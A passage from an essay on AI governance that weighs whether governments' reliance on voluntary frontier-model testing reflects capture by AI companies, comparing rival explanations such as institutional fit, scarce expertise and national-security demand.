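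In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that AI companies will define risk so that governments ask too little of them, while Sacks fears that the companies will get governments to overregulate everyone else. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were closer to Khlaaf and worried about weak or missing rules. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and one economist said barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

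*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out rivals. The exemption for small developers in Anthropic's June proposal also counts against Sacks's charge.

People on both sides also question their opponents' motives. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, accuses Sacks, a venture capitalist with large AI investments, of steering policy to benefit the industry. Sacks thinks developers should be responsible for making their technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Khlaaf sees leaving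 this to developers as the problem.

### Capture and its rivals

There are at least three possible explanations other than cognitive capture for why governments chose testing. It may have suited agencies without legal powers, governments may have copied the only people who knew how to examine a model, or security agencies may have wanted the results.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
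|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capture | Officials look for the dangers that companies stress and overlook others | Mostly true of the tests, but officials did not adopt the stronger rules that companies requested |
| Institutional fit | Agencies without legal powers test by consent, and regulators with powers use them | Mostly true: Ofcom investigated X, and the US road safety agency ordered crash reports |
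| Scarce expertise | Governments hire from companies at first, then rely on them less as their own staff learn | True of the hiring, but British testers still need companies' consent for access |
| National-security demand | Tests concentrate on weapons and cyberattack, and survive a change of government | Mostly true, especially since 2025, but it doesn't explain the early tests for self-replication |

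Institutional fit best explains why testing was voluntary, but Europe's experience suggests that it doesn't explain what the testers looked for. The European Commission can compel companies to cooperate, yet the code of practice under the AI Act singles out much the same dangers as UK AISI: weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Legal powers seem to affect what officials can do with a test result more than which risks they test for.

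Governments' security concerns explain much of that list and most of its later narrowing, such as the removal of bias from UK AISI's remit. The influence of companies and safety researchers is easiest to see in the items those concerns don't explain, above all self-replication.

Even if officials got some of their fears from the companies, those fears could be correct. The cyber results of 2026 and that summer's attacks by AI agents on real organisations make the warnings of 2023 look better founded than many critics thought. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces regulation's benefit. Testing has helped companies fix real flaws and has given defenders some warning, so critics could reasonably allege weak capture at most. In that case, the public would have lost the monitoring and review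 that officials might have funded instead.

Without the warnings from companies and researchers, ministers might have kept to their original plan for the £100 million and had no safety programme at all, instead of creating one built around incident reports. The government's internal papers from that spring and summer would be the best evidence of whether anyone seriously considered alternatives to testing.
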